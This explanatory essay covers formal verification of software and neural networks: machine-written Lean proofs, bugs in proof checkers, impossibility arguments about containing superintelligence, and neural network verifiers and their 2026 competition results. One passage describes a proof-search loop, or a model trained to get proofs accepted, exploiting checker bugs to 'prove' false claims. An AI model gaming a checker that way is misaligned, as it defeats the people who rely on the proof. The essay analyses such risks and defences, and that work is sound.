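Microsoft is trying this on code that changes often. It is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust, and a tool translates the Rust into Lean so that a team can verify it. The team adapts its proofs as engineers add optimisations for particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." By contrast, Inc. Russia reports that Apple has to be cautious about updating a cryptographic library it has verified, because each audit takes so long.

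Maintenance could be much less of a problem when proofs take little effort to write, since an agent can replace a broken proof. But people probably couldn't repair a proof of several million lines themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its Fermat proof is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Anyone who relies on a proof like that will probably need a capable model each time something changes.

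### Bugs in the checkers

Everything so far assumes that the checker is sound. An error in the kernel is worse than most bugs because anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who can use the error to prove that 0 = 1 can also prove that any given program never crashes.

Such errors do occur, and in 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. They also proved that a checker for most of Rocq's logic was correct, but had to assume that the logic was consistent. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a small verified checker. That seems fair for a person who isn't trying to, but it may not hold for a persistent model.

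When people stumble on a contradiction, they usually notice that something is wrong and report it, but an automatic loop stops at the first proof that the checker accepts. If the statement is false, any accepted proof must exploit a bug in the checker. If one attempt in ten million did so, a loop that made ten million attempts, more than any person would make, would have a 63 percent chance of "proving" something false. A model trained by rewarding accepted proofs could learn to look for such bugs.

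One defence is to run the finished proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Anthropic used two outside checkers on the Fermat proof. This takes very little work compared with writing the proof, so there is hardly any reason to skip it. Using several checkers doesn't protect against a mistake in the logic they all implement, but people have studied that logic far longer than they have studied any one program.

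Even when the kernel is sound, the rest of the trusted base can contain bugs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. The proof relied on this code being correct. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. He sells testing, but the results for CompCert and for Fonseca's distributed systems are consistent with his account.

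## Why learned systems do not fit the classical method

The proofs described so far are all about code that a person or a language model wrote to meet a specification. Such a proof needs a specification, a model of the system and a model of its environment. For a large system, it also needs a way to split the work into parts.

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" (Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, first circulated in 2016 and revised in 2022) examines what happens to these ingredients when the system is learned. Its main example is a car that brakes automatically. A camera takes pictures of the road, a neural network labels what is in them, such as pedestrians, and an ordinary program applies the brakes if something is in the way.

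### The missing formula for "pedestrian"

The specification for binary search fits in one sentence because "ascending order" has an exact definition. The matching sentence for the network is "Report a pedestrian if and only if the picture shows one", but a verifier can't use it until someone defines "shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers from 0 to 255, so there are

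256^1,800,000 > 10^4,300,000

possible pictures, and the definition has to sort all of them correctly. It might start with an upright shape that has a head and two legs. That leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a child mostly hidden by a parked van, and it lets in statues and posters. Extra clauses can deal with these cases, but nobody knows how to finish the list.

A hand-coded recogniser would have the same problem, as Seshia and colleagues point out, so neural networks do not cause it. The missing formula is a large part of why people train networks. If someone could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, programmers could probably turn the definition into a program and skip the training.

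Developers use a large set of labelled pictures instead. The labels act as the specification, but they cover only those pictures. A program that stored every labelled picture and answered "no pedestrian" to anything else would meet this specification. The labels may also be wrong. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that faulty sensors and human annotators both introduce errors, and that few verification tools can prove anything useful about a data set.

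Some properties of a network can be written as formulas. Robustness, for example, requires that no change smaller than a set size to an input image alters the network's answer. But a network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust, so proving robustness does not prove that the network recognises people.

### The model of the network

Training leaves the model of the system intact, at least in principle. The weights and arithmetic describe the network completely, unlike most models of physical machines, but they contain no record of why it works.

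A programmer who writes a loop usually has some idea why it gives the right result, and the invariant states that idea precisely. The seL4 team could find its 150 invariants because people had designed the kernel. Nobody designed a neural network's weights, so nobody can supply invariants for them, and a verifier has only the arithmetic to work from. A typical unit either outputs zero or passes on its sum, so 300 units allow up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of these two states. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the verifier has to establish that too. Seshia and colleagues used networks with up to 60 million weights for their braking example.

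A simple addition to seL4 left most of its proof intact, but retraining a network can change every weight slightly, and a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. Some robots keep learning while they work, so the network in use may no longer be the one that someone verified.

### The model of the street

The seL4 proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, because the kernel can refuse their requests. A car has no such control over a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. If the model of the street allows everything that is physically possible, the verifier will always find a crash, such as a lorry swerving across the road a moment before impact, so no braking system could pass. If the model excludes such events, the proof does not apply when they happen.

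A useful model has to fall somewhere in between and describe how people and vehicles tend to behave. Seshia and colleagues add that designers don't know all the relevant variables. A device driver interacts with the operating system through a fixed list of calls, but a camera provides only a partial and noisy record of the street. The model would also have to describe how the street appears to the camera in heavy rain or low sun. Some researchers hope to prove AI systems safe using a model of the whole relevant world, which poses the same problem on a much larger scale.

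### Dividing the proof

Programmers split a large proof by giving each component a contract. For the braking program, it might be the Hoare triple

{the report lists every pedestrian within 40 metres} brake {the car stops in time}

People could prove this given a model of the car. But they would then have to prove that the network makes the precondition true, which requires the formula nobody can write.

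Splitting the network itself into modules is no easier. Each of Parnas's modules hid a design decision behind a narrow interface. By contrast, two fully connected neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them, and any of these might matter. No designer assigned a particular group of units the task of finding legs. Researchers sometimes find units that respond to recognisable features, but they have only observed how the network usually behaves, so other components can't rely on that behaviour as they would on an interface.

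### What has moved since

Seshia and colleagues grouped the difficulties into five challenges and proposed three principles for each:

| Challenge | Proposed principles | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Combine known probabilities with free choice; work out which assumptions a proof needs and monitor them; learn models of people from data | Tools can generate varied traffic scenes for testing |
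| Specification | Specify the whole system first; combine yes-or-no rules with scores; infer specifications from data | Much for ordinary code, little for perception |
| Model of the network | Simplify networks automatically; produce explanations with the answers; vary meaningful features, such as the time of day, instead of pixels | Competition benchmarks reach a few million weights |
| Computation | Generate data under formal constraints; measure how well a property holds; reason about parts separately | Graphics processors help, but even simple analyses can take days |
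| Design | Train networks to meet a specification; confine learned parts within safe limits; switch to a verified backup when needed | Training for provable robustness exists but reduces accuracy |

Specifying the whole system first is probably the most useful of these ideas. It replaces "recognise every pedestrian" with "never hit one", from which engineers can derive what the network has to do. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

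d = vt + v² / 2a

to stop. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 21 metres. The network can therefore miss someone 80 metres ahead in one picture, provided it reports them well before they are 21 metres away. This makes the requirement smaller and more relevant, but someone still has to say which pictures show a person in the car's path.

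Specification writing has advanced most for ordinary code. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) describes an experiment in which three language models wrote contracts for C programs, with verification success rates of 83 to 95 percent. These rates measure how often a tool could prove the contracts, not whether the contracts expressed what anyone wanted. Contracts for C programs can also refer to variables by name, whereas a neural network has no variable called "pedestrian" for a contract to refer to.

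Neural network verifiers have improved a good deal, but the networks people want to verify have grown faster. Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the few million weights in the largest competition benchmarks with the hundreds of billions in some language models. They also find that most research covers a single model and leaves out the rest of the system, such as data processing and connections to outside tools. Generated text is even harder to specify than a label, since there is rarely one correct answer.

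### Cherniak's argument about the mind

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak argued that nobody could reasonably establish that a program was a correct and complete model of the human mind, even if they had the right program. He thought such a program would have to be huge, densely interconnected, full of shortcuts and badly organised.

He estimated its size by counting what a person knows. His list included 100,000 dictionary entries, 100,000 general facts and more than two million memories of particular events. The total came to about three million items, and he allowed for as many as 10 million. At 100 statements each, 10 million items would need a billion statements, about 100 times as many lines as the software then planned for the American "Star Wars" missile defence. Studies he cited had found about one bug per 100 statements even in properly tested software,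 which would mean 10 million bugs in the program.

The mind's structure makes this worse, because beliefs depend on one another and a mistake in one can spread to many others. A memory chip can be enormous and still reliable because its cells are largely independent, so engineers can test it piece by piece. Cherniak also suspected that the mind is a "kludge", a patchwork of special-purpose procedures with no elegant principles on which to base a proof.

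The shortcuts are necessary because perfect reasoning takes too long. If a computer had started at the big bang to check whether 140 independent beliefs were consistent by trying every combination of true and false, it still wouldn't have finished, even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. A mind therefore has to use methods that are fast but sometimes wrong. To verify such a method, someone has to say which errors are acceptable, how often, and in which situations. Cherniak thought the answers depended too much on human purposes to be defined cleanly.

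This last argument applies most directly to trained networks. Nobody expects a pedestrian recogniser to be perfect, and an error rate of one in 10,000 pictures means little without knowing which pictures were used. The arguments from size and interconnection also apply to large language models, but less so to a recogniser for one kind of object, which is much smaller than a mind. It is less certain that networks are kludges, because training might produce a tidy structure that people have not yet found. Cherniak expected designs based on neuron-like units to make evaluation harder.

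Cherniak's doubts about proof have aged less well. He argued that a proof of a big program would be so unwieldy that it would introduce new errors, and he quoted Parnas's remark that the programs he had seen proved were all well under 500 lines. Small proof checkers have largely solved the problem of errors in long proofs. Cherniak's target was also more demanding than safety, since a faithful model of the mind would have to reproduce even its mistakes. He didn't claim to have an impossibility proof, and he allowed that a simpler program might match human abilities. But he asked whether people could rationally rely on a fully intelligent program as much as they rely on a human taxi driver. People trust taxi drivers without proof, but they have long experience of how drivers fail.

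### Rice's theorem and containment

Other writers do claim impossibility proofs, most of which start from Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. It states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, applied this kind of reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagined a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, someone could then write this program:

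```
run T on input I
harm people
```

Assuming that running T harms nobody by itself, the new program does harm if and only if T eventually stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with intelligence, since the program it uses as a counterexample is two lines long. The same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for word processors. It still allows imperfect checkers, which can give the right answer for many programs and "don't know" for the rest. Sound tools such as Astrée already work this way, and Rice's theorem does not rule out proving a particular program correct.

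Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment to finding "busy beavers", tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No program can solve the problem for machines of every size, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a proof that Rocq checked. In 2016, about 40 five-state machines had still been unresolved.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" anticipates the reply that one can restrict the class of programs. It argues that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, which would put it beyond formal verification. But the seL4 microkernel can also run any program, and there is a proof that its access controls still hold. The paper's result depends on defining containment as blocking a program if and only if it would do harm. A barrier that also blocks some harmless actions doesn't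 have to make that exact distinction. The paper accepts that complete isolation might work but would give up the benefits of the AI, so the practical dispute is about how much usefulness a cautious barrier must give up.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the theoretical conclusion. Using a different formalism for machine traits, he finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so it may be possible to decide whether a machine is contained or moral.

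### Safety, trust and general intelligence

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It has general intelligence if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

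Suppose A is an AI system that examines programs and says whether they always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A itself always gives an answer and never answers at random. Someone writes a program G that contains a copy of A:

```
if A says that G always stops, then loop forever
otherwise stop
```

If A output that G always stops, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. A therefore never gives that answer if it is safe, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument to prove that G stops, so a human can solve a problem that A cannot.

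The results depend heavily on the definition of general intelligence, since a system that solved every problem in science and engineering would fail to qualify because of one puzzle built to defeat it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that people may use more practical notions of safety and trust. They also don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. Their stronger point is that extending A to solve the puzzle doesn't help for long, because someone can build a new puzzle around the extended system.

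A version of the result also covers finite running times, which matters because real computers don't run forever. For any time limit T, one can construct a program that provably doesn't stop within T steps, but that a safe system can't classify unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. A human who trusts the system has a short proof that the program doesn't stop within T steps, however large T is.

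### Programs designed to be verified

The usual reply to these theorems is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a few components and operations that provably have the desired property, then building only systems that combine them. This approach, which type systems already use, yields an unlimited number of verified systems without a universal checker.

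A trained network partly fits this description. An ordinary recogniser carries out a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so Turing's result does not rule out verifying it. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle try all 2^L inputs. The problem is therefore decidable, but L is 14.4 million for the camera picture, so trying every input is infeasible. Engineers can also guarantee some properties by design. For example, a final step can keep the output between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are.

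Recognising pedestrians, however, depends on the weights, and training didn't assemble those from verified parts. Melo and colleagues suggest working around this with an ordinary program, the judge, that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, however bad the network is. But they assume that someone has already written the judge, and a judge that could tell whether the network had missed a pedestrian would make the network unnecessary. A judge for the car's actions is more realistic, because it could forbid acceleration when the radar detects an obstacle within stopping distance, without knowing whether the obstacle is a person.

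An AI agent runs a program that calls a language model in a loop. Each call can end after a fixed number of tokens, but the program may keep making calls indefinitely. Limiting the number of calls ensures that the agent stops. Even then, a judge that checks one output at a time may miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a finite system can still be too big to check, and that a guarantee for one version of a self-modifying system doesn't extend to the next. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system's next change to itself will preserve its safety. This is again a result about arbitrary systems. Developers could require a checkable proof for every change and reject any change without one. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably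 counts this as a sacrifice of generality, but developers might well accept it.

So the impossibility theorems don't rule out verifying a particular trained network. The obstacles to verifying the pedestrian recogniser are its size and the missing formula, and no theorem shows that either is permanent.

### Random behaviour and learned behaviour

People often say that AI systems resist verification because they are unpredictable, but that word covers two separate difficulties. A system may give random answers, or its behaviour may come from training, and either can happen without the other:

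| | Written by people | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | Binary search | Pedestrian recogniser |
| Random answers | Rabin's test for prime numbers | Language model that draws tokens at random |

Michael Rabin's test checks whether a large number is prime by using randomly chosen numbers. Each round has at most a 1 in 4 chance of missing that the number isn't prime. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

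(1/4)^20 ≈ 10^−12

or about one in a trillion. Nobody can predict which random numbers the program will choose, but the bound has a complete mathematical proof. Randomness changes the kind of statement that people prove, and there are well-developed methods for proving statements about probabilities.

The pedestrian recogniser, by contrast, may have started training with random weights, but its weights are now fixed, so in principle the same picture always produces the same answer. However, nobody can tell what answer it will give for a new picture without running the network. Switching off the random draws makes a language model repeatable too, but its weights are no easier to understand.

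People can misread a learned system's error rate if they treat it like that of a randomised algorithm. If Rabin's primality test gives a wrong answer, running it again with new random numbers will very probably correct it. If an image recogniser is wrong on 1 percent of test pictures, the chance comes from the choice of pictures and not from the network, so running the network again on a picture it gets wrong repeats the error.

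## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Nobody can specify what a pedestrian recogniser should do with every possible picture. But people can ask a precise question about pictures that are very close to one they have already labelled: does the network's answer stay the same if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker? If N is the network, x is a list of input numbers and e is the largest change allowed, the general form of the question is

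For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for all i, does N(x′) have property P?

For robustness, P means the original label still gets the highest score. P can also be a limit on the output, or a rule that changing a sensitive detail about a person doesn't change the decision. The region can be any range of inputs someone cares about, not just the inputs around a single example.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can move up or down by up to two steps, there are 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, pictures to cover, so a proof has to handle many of them at once. Dolcetti and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into two kinds. Complete methods, given enough time, either prove the property or find a counterexample. Incomplete methods are faster but can fail to prove a property that is true.

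### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

The typical unit described earlier computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its graph is flat for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z, so it bends at zero. Without these bends, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, whose largest and smallest values over a region would be easy to find.

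Suppose z lies between l and u for all inputs in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Either way, the ReLU is linear over the region, so a verifier can treat it as a single case. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is uncertain, and the verifier may have to treat z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate problems. It may have to split each of these again at the next uncertain ReLU, so k uncertain ReLUs can lead to 2^k problems.

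Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, here by running the network on it, and that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that people believe are hard. Their proof turns the formulas that SAT solvers work on into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or c" becomes

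1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. A final unit adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if some choice of inputs satisfies every condition. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the output can reach n could therefore solve any SAT problem quickly.

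The theorem is about the worst case. SAT solvers handle very large practical formulas even though their problem is equally hard in the worst case, and network verifiers may also work well in practice.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One version used a lookup table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and these needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

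Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can miss a bad case that falls between the ones it tests. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs these mismatches as it searches. It splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only after repairing it five times. The deepest search split 69 of the 300 ReLUs, because settling a few often determined the rest.

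Reluplex proved for 42 of the networks that they never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A harder property, about distant, slower aircraft, was proved for 41 networks in about 110 hours total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

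In the robustness tests, larger regions took much longer to check because they make more ReLUs uncertain. Around one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds for e = 0.01 and about four hours for e = 0.1.

These properties are useful because a range of input distances and angles describes a situation that a pilot would recognise, which a range of pixel values seldom does. But the proofs cover only the network's advice, and Katz and colleagues noted that someone would still have to show that following it avoids a collision. They also used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and warned that their checks on rounding errors did not guarantee that the proofs were sound.

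### Tracking where the numbers came from

Many verifiers avoid most splits by calculating bounds on the output first. The simplest way is to use intervals, as in abstract interpretation. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and these units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

We want to prove that y is at least −0.3. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ReLUs are therefore certain to pass on their inputs, and h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0.3, 0.7]. Interval subtraction gives

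y in [0.3 − 0.7, 0.7 − 0.3] = [−0.4, 0.4]

This isn't enough, because it allows y = −0.4. As in the earlier sensor program, separate intervals lose the connection between two values. Here h₁ is smallest when x₁ = 0.9, but h₂ is largest when x₁ = 1.1.

Instead of keeping only the intervals, a verifier can keep the linear expressions:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂

Now x₁ cancels out, and since x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, y is between −0.2 and 0.2. This proves the property.

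The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that abstract interpretation works well on networks in practice, although loose approximations can cause "stupid mistakes". Verifiers can also use shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra to record relationships between values.

### Bounding an uncertain ReLU

The linear expressions were exact because neither ReLU was uncertain. Suppose x₂ can now range from 0.4 to 1.2, and we want to prove that y is at most 0.25. The input to the first ReLU, z = x₁ − x₂, then ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, so that ReLU is uncertain. The second ReLU still always passes on its input.

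A verifier can replace the bend with straight lines above and below it. The line above runs from the ReLU's value at z = −0.3, which is 0, to its value at z = 0.7, which is 0.7:

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.7z + 0.21

Substituting this into y gives

y ≤ 0.7(x₁ − x₂) + 0.21 − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1.21 − 0.3x₁ − 1.7x₂

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, where it is 0.26. This bound is slightly too high to prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If z ≥ 0, then y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at most 0.2. If z ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y = 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most −0.3. Both bounds are below 0.25, so the property is true.

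| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---:|
| Intervals | 0.4 |
| Straight lines | 0.26 |
| Straight lines and one split | 0.2 |

The last bound is exact, since y equals 0.2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4. Calculating bounds and then splitting only the cases they leave unsettled is called branch and bound.

The CROWN family of methods does this for large networks. It starts from the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until it has a bound in terms of the inputs. For an uncertain ReLU, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the function, so the slope can be chosen freely within that range. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, using much the same technique that training uses to adjust weights. A badly chosen slope can loosen the bound but can't make it false, so this part of the search doesn't have to be reliable.

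β-CROWN makes better use of the splits. In the case z ≤ 0 above, the bound of −0.3 came from x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, but that point belongs to the other case, because there z is 0.5. Since x₂ − x₁ is never negative when z ≤ 0, we can add any positive multiple of it to an upper bound:

y ≤ 1 − x₁ − x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁)

With β = 1 this becomes 1 − 2x₁, which is at most −0.8, the true maximum for that case. Again the verifier can search for a good β without risking a false result. The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. Later additions cover functions other than ReLUs.

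### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) describes networks and specifications that grew larger and more complex each year. The latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

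α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks, with less than two minutes for each. Nine years earlier, some of these had taken days or had not finished. Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of those properties, whereas the three best tools proved 139.

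Besides changes to pixels, the problems include checking whether a controller keeps an aircraft model stable, whether predicted settings for a power grid stay close to physical limits, and whether an estimate of an engine part's remaining life moves in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Most of the networks have at most a few million parameters (weights and similar numbers). The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million.

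Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary. On a set of much smaller image classifiers with thousands of varying inputs, it solved 38 of 60 problems, many of which the organisers had chosen because they were hard.

The 94 percent also depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third, 1,080, concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 91 percent of the rest. Participants vote on which sets of problems go into the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed seven of the 24 sets. But the team had removed many of the easiest problems from some of these, which would tend to lower the scores.

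Counterexamples are easy to check, but a reported proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such case. Rounding adds to the difficulty because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. An input very close to the boundary can therefore count as a counterexample on one machine but not on another.

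Trust is a more pressing concern with the runner-up, Vibecheck, because its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, but nobody has proved it correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verifier, as with the proofs that language models write in Lean.

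### Training networks to be verifiable

Unlike ordinary training, verifiable training optimizes a network to be easier to verify. It calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a small region of inputs around each training example, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst output the bounds allow. The resulting weights tend to give tight bounds and correct answers throughout each region.

One set of problems from the 2026 competition used networks trained this way. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report standard accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it labels correctly, and certified accuracy, which is the share for which α,β-CROWN can also prove that no change within the limit alters the label.

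| Pictures | Largest change to a pixel value | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinarily trained networks label more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and networks that are provably robust to changes of 8/255 are almost 40 percentage points less accurate. Few companies would accept that loss, and in a safety system the extra mistakes could do more harm than the attacks that the proof rules out.

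A wider version of the first network had slightly better standard accuracy, 85.4 percent, but lower certified accuracy, 60.3 percent. Part of the drop in certified accuracy may be due to the verifier, which ran out of time on 14 percent of the pictures even with 1,000 seconds for each.

In principle, verifiability and accuracy need not conflict. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a theorem showing that, for any given network, there is a close one whose robustness can be proved with interval analysis. But the number of steps needed to construct that network probably grows exponentially with the size of the input space, so the theorem offers little practical help.

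### Transformers

Language models are transformers, a type of network that is particularly hard for verifiers to handle. At each position in the text, a transformer takes a weighted average of information from other positions. It calculates the weights from the text, in a step called attention. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it involves exponentials and division. These operations produce curves, so splitting a case in two doesn't make it linear, as it would for a straight line with a bend.

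In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues verified transformers of up to three layers that classify the sentiment of a review. Their proofs covered small changes to the numbers that represent one or two words. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The property to be verified is that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label.

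A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times as large. Choosing a region is also harder for text. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, the sentence has 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, versions. A verifier can draw a box around the numbers that represent all of them, but most points in that box don't correspond to any text.

The competition's two sentence classifiers show how easy it is to overstate what has been verified. One decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers, and a tiny network classifies the result. The verifier checks only the tiny network, over a box containing the vectors for a sentence and some automatically generated paraphrases. Other paraphrases may lie outside the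 box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

In September 2026 Hai Duong and colleagues proposed ZonoGPT as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Even with better tools, researchers would still need a property to verify. "The next token stays the same" is easy to state but not very useful for a model that may write thousands of tokens, since a harmless early change of wording can alter everything after it. No one has proved anything like "never helps with an attack" for the most capable models, and there isn't even an agreed formula for it.

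### What a robustness proof covers

A robustness proof is valuable against an attacker who can make only the changes it covers, because it shows that none of those changes will succeed, including ones that no attack program has found. It also guards against small sensor errors, provided they stay within the range the proof covers.

A proof of robustness doesn't establish that the original answer was right. A network that never reports a pedestrian is robust, but it is wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. Each proof also covers only the region around one picture. Changing each pixel value by up to two steps allows about 10^2,147 versions of a small picture, but there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of that size, and new pictures from the street will almost certainly lie outside every verified region. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness that compares every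 pair of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

The distance in the formula poorly matches what people consider a small change. Moving a picture one pixel to the left looks trivial but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Rain, a sticker or a different camera angle can change them even more. One set of problems in the competition describes actual camera movement, which is closer to what a robot needs. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

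A proof that covers slight changes to one prompt doesn't protect a language model from an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. The collision-avoidance proofs are more relevant to safety because they cover whole situations and rule out specific bad advice. Their approach works best when a network has a few meaningful inputs and someone can say which outputs are dangerous.

### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

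The proofs so far treat the network as arithmetic and don't explain why it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the procedure that a network's weights carry out. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used such explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs, not just those near an example.

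"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers, each with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This method requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64.

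The networks turned out to give larger numbers more attention, then copy the number with the most attention to the output. Because attention takes a weighted average, the worst lists contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. This leaves on the order of 64^3, or about 262,000, combinations to check instead of 16.8 million. The proof now depends on a fact about how the network combines its inputs, which the team also had to prove.

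Still shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, and bound how far the real scores depart from it. The team wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks trained from different random starts. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but for proofs of similar length, a more accurate explanation gave a stronger guarantee.

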